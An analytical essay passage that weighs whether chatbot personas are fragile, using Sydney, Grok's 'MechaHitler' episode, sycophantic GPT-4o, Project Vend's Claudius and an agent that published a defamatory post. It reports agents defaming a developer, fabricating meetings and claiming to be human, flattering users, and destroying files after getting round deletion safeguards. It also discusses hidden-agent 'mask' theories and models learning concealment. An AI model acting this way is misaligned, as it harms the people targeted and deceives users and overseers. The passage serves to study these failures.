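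It is also uncertain how far the agent acted alone. The operator claimed to have sent mostly very short messages and not to have read the post before it appeared. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* shows that the agent published it 8 hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests automation. Shambaugh, who may not be impartial because the post targeted him, estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote it without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was posing as an agent.

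The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports that the operator had switched between models from several companies. We don't know which model wrote the post, so we cannot say whose assistant character failed to hold. Running the same models with and without the file's combative lines, then rejecting their code, would show how much those lines contributed.

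### The shopkeeper in a blazer

Claude Sonnet 3.7's self-description failed in a stranger way in 2025, when Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had it run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers over Slack. Its system prompt identified it as "a digital agent".

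On 31 March Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another supplier and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes or make deliveries, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

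Claudius recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting, which never took place, where security staff told it that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. Claudius repeated this explanation to employees and went back to work. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or why it ended.

Claudius's claim to be human contradicted its system prompt, so obedience cannot explain it. Marks and colleagues attribute it to the many human characters the model draws on when it plays the Assistant. In human writing, a shopkeeper who negotiates with suppliers is nearly always a person, so a long record of such dealings might have made the model more likely to speak as a human. Claudius later returned to its usual self-description through another false story.

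Claudius's values do not seem to have changed along with its identity. During the trial it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for help making harmful substances, although Anthropic does not say whether anyone tested this during the two days when its identity changed. Roughly the reverse happened with Mythos 5, which behaved badly while its identity apparently stayed the same.

### Telling a lapse of character from a mistake

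Claudius also made many mistakes unrelated to who it took itself to be. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and asked customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. Marks and colleagues compare such failures to a novel's characters getting the boiling point of water wrong because the novelist doesn't know it. The character hasn't changed, but the author doesn't know enough to write it properly.

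Mythos 5's attack is harder to excuse in this way, because the same model could interpret the evidence correctly when shown it out of context. The blog post about Shambaugh contained ordinary factual errors, but publishing a personal attack was not that kind of error. Some failures, such as Claudius's, fall in between. Claudius gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and Anthropic speculated that its training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please. If so, the shop lost money partly because the model kept to its usual assistant character.

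Counts of agents' misbehaviour rarely separate these causes. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour among more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the developer or user. In some cases coding agents destroyed important files after getting round safeguards against deletion, which is more than a slip. But a posted screenshot seldom shows how the same model would have behaved without the task, so we usually cannot tell from it whether the agent's character had changed or had always allowed this.

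## How strongly do these episodes count as evidence of fragile characters?

The table applies the five questions from the start to the three swings and the goblin habit. Only the companies know several of the answers.

| Question | Sydney, 2023 | Grok, July 2025 | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Goblins, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | The conversation, including search results; earlier training undisclosed | Eleven restored instructions; earlier training undisclosed | The weights, after training that included a new reward signal | The weights, after a reward meant for one personality setting |
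| How large was the change? | From a few messages to two hours of pressure | Three lines mattered, according to xAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Which traits moved? | Manner and self-description; values unclear | Manner, values and self-description | Manner and values | Vocabulary; any other traits undisclosed |
| Did the new behaviour persist? | Often within a session, though a search could end it; share of sessions undisclosed | For 16 hours, on X only; share of replies undisclosed | In ordinary conversations until the rollback | Across several models |
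| Did undoing the change restore the old character? | New sessions began afresh; Microsoft had no earlier version to reinstall | Yes, in a private test by xAI | OpenAI reinstalled earlier weights but also changed the prompt | Partly; a later model still had the habit |

The gaps in the second row matter most. A character is fragile if a small push changes it a lot, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how strong a push the training gave GPT-4o or the models that talked about goblins. We can see what pushed Sydney, because users published their messages, but we don't know what kind of training had shaped its character. People have therefore drawn quite different conclusions from the same events.

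### A role with little written into it

Much of the case for fragility comes from *the void*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025). When developers built the first chat assistants, they asked a network to predict the words of a helpful AI, although its training text contained no such AI. They supplied a handful of adjectives, chiefly helpful, honest and harmless, and the network had to make up the rest. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist adds that most, and possibly all, of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants are either choices someone made early on, perhaps without much thought, or unspecified details that the models filled in.

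In nostalgebraist's view, teaching the assistant to describe itself as a text predictor makes this worse. A text predictor could produce almost anything, so the description gives no guidance about what the character would say next.

If training left parts of a character undefined, a conversation or a search result can fill them in. Grok 4 had no surname and took "MechaHitler" from the web. The rules that users extracted from Sydney covered its name and its secrets but included little about how to behave in a quarrel. nostalgebraist also suggests that anyone who knew a better-defined character could predict its refusals, as they could a friend's. At present, users may not be able to predict which version of the character they will get on a particular attempt.

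A thin beginning doesn't have to produce a weak character, though. Richard Ngo replied to the essay that human identities start out thin too. A child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, work it out over the years, and can grow into a reliably polite adult. *Humans Are Voids Too* (Kind, 2025) makes a similar point about adults, who speak as different characters when they improvise on stage or switch between ways of talking. The essay explains where the assistant's character came from, but not how stable it is now.

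Evan Hubinger, who had collected the Sydney transcripts in 2023, agreed with most of the essay but doubted that public discussion of misbehaving AI does much to cause the misbehavior. He imagined a model with only two personas, one good and one bad. More talk of dangerous AI in the training text might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits. Each bit doubles the odds, so two bits would turn even odds into 4 to 1. He argued that post-training has an effect many orders of magnitude larger, so it mostly determines which persona the model adopts more readily. If he is right, blanks and bad influences left from pre-training shouldn't matter much by the time a chatbot is released.

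Vivek Hebbar thought this sort of argument reduced the worry by only about half, and he wanted research on how well early biases survive later training. Minder and colleagues have since run such an experiment. Their small models all received the same post-training but still ranked their values differently, depending on the text they were trained on earlier. That counts against Hubinger's view, at least for small models with modest post-training.

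Chris Leong pointed out that there is less of a void than there used to be, because developers now write detailed specifications of how their models should behave. Another commenter thought Claude was distinctive largely because Anthropic has a model judge answers against a written set of principles, which gives more consistent signals than many human raters do. If they are right, Sydney may be a poor guide to the chatbots of 2026. But a specification doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's specification already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

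The thin-role view explains Sydney and Grok 4's searches well, but it explains little about ChatGPT, where GPT-4o became more flattering because OpenAI retrained it. The view is weakest on changes like this, which context didn't cause. Anyone who holds this view also has to explain why some laboratory models kept a trained persona when researchers told them to drop it.

### Obedience as the stable trait

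In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Max Read illustrates the opposite reading by comparing Grok, in its early attempts at humour, to an anxious butler whose employer has ordered him to be rude. xAI had trained an obliging assistant and then told it to be snarky, so it was being obliging even when it was rude. Musk's complaint that Grok was too eager to please describes much the same trait.

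On this view, a large change in behavior after a change of prompt is not evidence of instability. The best evidence for this view comes from Grok. Its political answers changed with the dated prompts in the New York Times experiment, services without the restored instructions were unaffected, and xAI says that deleting those instructions ended the problem.

Read thinks Grok's deference to Musk went beyond its instructions. During the July outburst, Grok answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as though it were Musk. To explain this and Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, Read suggests that the training text contained a lot about Grok's supposed resemblance to its owner, and that Grok came to model itself on him. Sean Goedecke, in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard to give LLMs the right personality*, has a simpler guess about the Epstein reply: if the prompt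 told Grok to respond as Musk would, Grok would naturally say "I" when asked about Musk. xAI's published account supports neither explanation.

The obedience reading is hard to test because it can explain almost any result. Grok's restored instructions told it to match the tone of a post, but also to be truth-seeking and neutral, so either a hateful reply or a refusal would count as obedience. Only behaviour that the instructions didn't address can count against this reading, such as the remark about a Jewish surname that Grok seems to have volunteered in July. Even if a chatbot were perfectly obedient, its values would be only as stable as its instructions.

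The reading fits the other episodes poorly. None of Sydney's known rules called for threats or declarations of love. Describing GPT-4o's flattery as obedience to what users wanted to hear only renames the trait that training had increased.

### One character exchanged for another

Goedecke holds a version of the third position. His view is close to the persona selection model, with the possible characters laid out in a "personality space". A developer who wants a slightly more right-wing chatbot may get a much more extreme one, because training moves the model towards whatever lies near the rewarded answers. He gives the example of Google's image generator, which produced pictures of black Nazis in February 2024 after Google had pushed it towards diversity.

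Before xAI published its explanation, Goedecke bet that the July outburst came mainly from retraining, since it seemed too extreme for a prompt to have caused. That bet looks weaker now because the fault affected only one product. His account fits GPT-4o better, since its flattery came with new weights, appeared without users asking for it, and lasted until OpenAI restored the old weights. It also explains how OpenAI could try to make a subtle improvement and fail.

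But Goedecke himself calls the GPT-4o episode "a failure of degree, not of kind", which undercuts the idea that one character replaced another. OpenAI wanted a model that made people feel good and got one that overdid it, which sounds like the old character with one trait exaggerated. Stronger evidence of a replacement would be several traits changing together in directions nobody had rewarded, as they did in the fine-tuning experiments on insecure code. Persistence isn't enough either, since nobody would say that ChatGPT became someone else when its mentions of goblins outlasted the personality setting they came from and continued in a later model.

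It is also doubtful that the new character was stable. The altered GPT-4o was fully available for only a few days, and no published test measured how well it kept its manner when told to behave differently. OpenAI says its emergency prompt quickly reduced much of the harm. If so, a few lines of text were enough to change the new manner, which counts against the view that one stable character had replaced another.

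### What might lie behind the persona

The argument so far assumes that the persona is the only thing in the system with aims. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the network behind it might have aims too.

At one extreme is the view that the persona is a mask. On this view, the network is an agent with its own goals, possibly alien ones, and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. People who hold this view often picture the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a smiling face. Marks and colleagues compare it to an actor playing Hamlet who could have the prince call for higher pay for actors, though the monster may not have a human mind as an actor does. Some people use the shoggoth image without assuming so much agency. Colin Fraser, quoted by Willison (2025), calls Claude a character and the shoggoth real, but his shoggoth wants only to produce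 text that is statistically likely to please its raters.

At the other extreme, the network is a neutral simulator that predicts what the Assistant would say and has no preferences about it. Training might add simple mechanisms, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, without creating an agent other than the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility, which they call a router: a mechanism that selects which persona speaks. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking. The network might learn to switch personas until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it. The router could be quite crude, and it might fail in situations unlike its training. But the chatbot would always speak as one persona or another.

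A sudden personality change fits all of these views. If Sydney's persona was a mask, its threats were the agent behind the mask revealing itself. If a router was at work, it chose badly in a kind of conversation that was not in its training. On the simulator view, an argument had made a hostile speaker the most likely one to continue the text. Will Petillo uses Sydney's behaviour to introduce an interview about simulator theory, but it would suit an article about masks just as well. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first, and Sydney's threats are about equally probable under all three.

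Marks and colleagues describe an imaginary case in which a user would read the same denial whether a persona was lying or the network had switched personas. The network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, no persona is lying, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics.

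Telling these views apart would require evidence from many conversations. A hidden agent should pursue the same end through different personas, so researchers would look for a purpose shared by Sydney, Venom and the polite Bing that answered searches. A router should change personas when doing so brings some benefit. If a router had produced GPT-4o's flattery, users who prefer blunt answers might have met a blunt persona that won their approval just as well. A simulator should produce whichever speaker the text makes most likely, whether or not anyone benefits. OpenAI may have the data to check the prediction about routers, but it has not published such an analysis.

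Evidence from outside the swings counts mildly against both the strongest mask view and pure simulation. Marks and colleagues mention that an assistant told to repeat one word over and over eventually starts producing text that resembles its training data. The persona has gone by then, and the output looks like ordinary text prediction, with no sign of a secret plan. This counts against the strongest mask view, though a cautious agent might have no reason to reveal itself at such a moment. Pure simulation is harder to defend because post-training does create some new machinery. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, just under 1 per cent of a model's internal features were specific to the post-trained version. Claude's bias towards the coin-flip outcome it would prefer is also hard to square with neutral prediction. Marks and colleagues conclude that these observations do little to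 settle the matter.

Training can also make a model seem to be masking a hidden agent when there was none to begin with. The writer janus describes how this might happen with Sydney. Suppose later models tend to imitate Sydney because they have read about it, and the developer responds by penalising every mention of it. The models may stop talking about Sydney without losing what they know, and may learn more generally that they are supposed to conceal things. The developer's correction would have taught this concealment, although observers would take a later outburst as a model's true nature breaking through. janus would rather train models to acknowledge Sydney and distinguish themselves from it.

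### How many failures should we expect to hear about?

Sydney, MechaHitler and the flattering ChatGPT are famous because they went wrong. Developers also change their chatbots' prompts, training and software without any public incident, and an estimate of how fragile the characters are should count those changes too.

A worked example shows how much they matter. All its figures are invented. Suppose that developers have made 200 changes to deployed chatbots. If characters are robust, a change causes a visible failure 0.5 per cent of the time, and if they are fragile, 20 per cent of the time. With a failure rate of p and n independent changes,

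chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, if the characters are robust, and effectively 100 per cent if they are fragile. Someone who learns only that there has been a failure should multiply the odds in favour of fragility by 1 ÷ 0.63, or about 1.6. A person who began undecided would end up 61 per cent confident that the characters were fragile, which is a very small change for such a widely reported event.

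Suppose we know of exactly three failures. If we also knew that there had been 200 changes and that every failure had become public, three would be strong evidence of robustness, because robust characters would produce one failure on average and fragile ones about 40. But this depends entirely on those two assumptions, and if they change, the same three failures could support a different conclusion.

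| What we know | Probability if robust | Probability if fragile | Which the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one failure in 200 changes | 63% | Almost 100% | Fragile, by 1.6 to 1 |
| Exactly three failures in 200 changes, all reported | 6% | Practically zero | Robust, overwhelmingly |
| Exactly three reported failures in 200 changes, where 7.5% of failures become public | 0.006% | 23% | Fragile, by about 3,500 to 1 |
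| Exactly three failures in 15 changes, all reported | 0.005% | 25% | Fragile, by about 4,700 to 1 |

In the third row, a fragile character fails 40 times, but if only 7.5 per cent of failures reach the public, we see three headlines, the same number we observe in the example. The total number of changes also matters, as the last row shows, because three failures are few among 200 changes but many among 15. Without both a reporting rate and a total, we can't even tell whether the evidence is for or against fragility.

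Even complete records showing three failures in 200 changes would not show that the failure rate was as low as 0.5 per cent. At a rate of 2 per cent, we would expect four failures and would see exactly three about 20 per cent of the time, which is a better fit than 0.5 per cent gives. Three failures would, however, rule out a character that collapses after every fifth change.

Some failures probably go unreported. OpenAI says that the goblin habit crept in subtly, unlike faults that show up as a collapsing test score or a sudden jump in a training measurement. The word was counted only because a researcher had a hunch. The company then removed what it could of the habit and used an instruction to suppress the rest in its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, who wrote that developers keep system prompts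 as short as they can, so without that instruction the model would presumably mention goblins a lot. Outsiders can't make that inference when a company keeps its prompts private.

Companies also rarely publish the total number of updates. Willison (2025) points to an exception, OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates. Counting the withdrawn update as one failure in five would bring back the selection bias, because we are looking at this series only because one of its updates caused a scandal. Under the invented rates, exactly one failure in five has a probability of 41 per cent for a fragile character and 2.5 per cent for a robust one. That would favour fragility by about 17 to 1 if we had chosen the series without regard to its failure. But if the 200 changes were divided among 40 chatbots with five updates each, there would be a 63 per cent chance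 of at least one series containing a failure even if every character were robust.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. The goblins would count if the definition included any unintended habit, but not if it included only changes in values. Most developers have not said which definition they would use, and a company that chose one after seeing the results could get almost any rate it wanted.

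### Gaps and motives in the published record

Even a full list of incidents would leave each one hard to interpret, partly because so much of the training is secret. We can't tell how surprising Sydney's collapse was without knowing whether Microsoft had trained it to recover from a bad turn. There is even some doubt about which network Grok was running on. According to Read, Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, took Grok's identification with Musk as a sign that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before announcing it. Walls inferred this from the bot's behaviour, and xAI's explanation doesn't mention it. If he was right, xAI restored old instructions but applied them to a new model, which could be why they had such an extreme effect.

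Developers also tend to change several things at once. For GPT-4o, OpenAI named changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. These three changes allow eight combinations, including the old model with none of them. Testing each change alone, as OpenAI did, covers three combinations, and the old model is a fourth. That leaves four uncovered, including the one that people used. Later accounts make the cause sound more certain than it is. The Decoder writes that the memory feature made the effect stronger, but OpenAI had claimed this only for some cases.

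Allowing for provocation when judging these episodes is harder than it looks. A character that breaks only after two hours of deliberate pressure is more stable than one that breaks at a greeting, so we would want to know how much pressure each failure took. Published transcripts seldom include the unsuccessful attempts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a certain kind of message produces a striking reply 2 per cent of the time. Someone who tries it 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one such reply, and the striking replies are the ones that get posted.

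The same thing happens on a larger scale without anyone trying. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a million of them had a bizarre conversation, 500 people a week would have a screenshot to share, even though the chatbot behaved normally for everyone else. Screenshots can also miss the worst replies. Bing wrote paragraphs about revenge for Ben Thompson of Stratechery, but they disappeared before he could capture them, so his description is the only record.

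Finally, most of what we know about causes comes from companies that had a product to defend. Microsoft blamed unusually long sessions, and xAI blamed instructions it had already deleted. These explanations may well be true, but they also make the problem sound contained. xAI's account of its February prompt edit was more plainly self-serving. According to Read, the company attributed the edit to a former OpenAI employee who had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture".

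A company's statement deserves more trust when it is embarrassing or when others can check it. Willison found OpenAI's first post about GPT-4o "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, which reminded him of the reports engineers write after an outage. In the second post, OpenAI admitted that it had released the update even though expert testers had felt something was off. OpenAI had little to gain by inventing this admission, which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* used against it. OpenAI's claim that a new reward signal had weakened an older one deserves less trust, because nobody outside the company can rerun the training.
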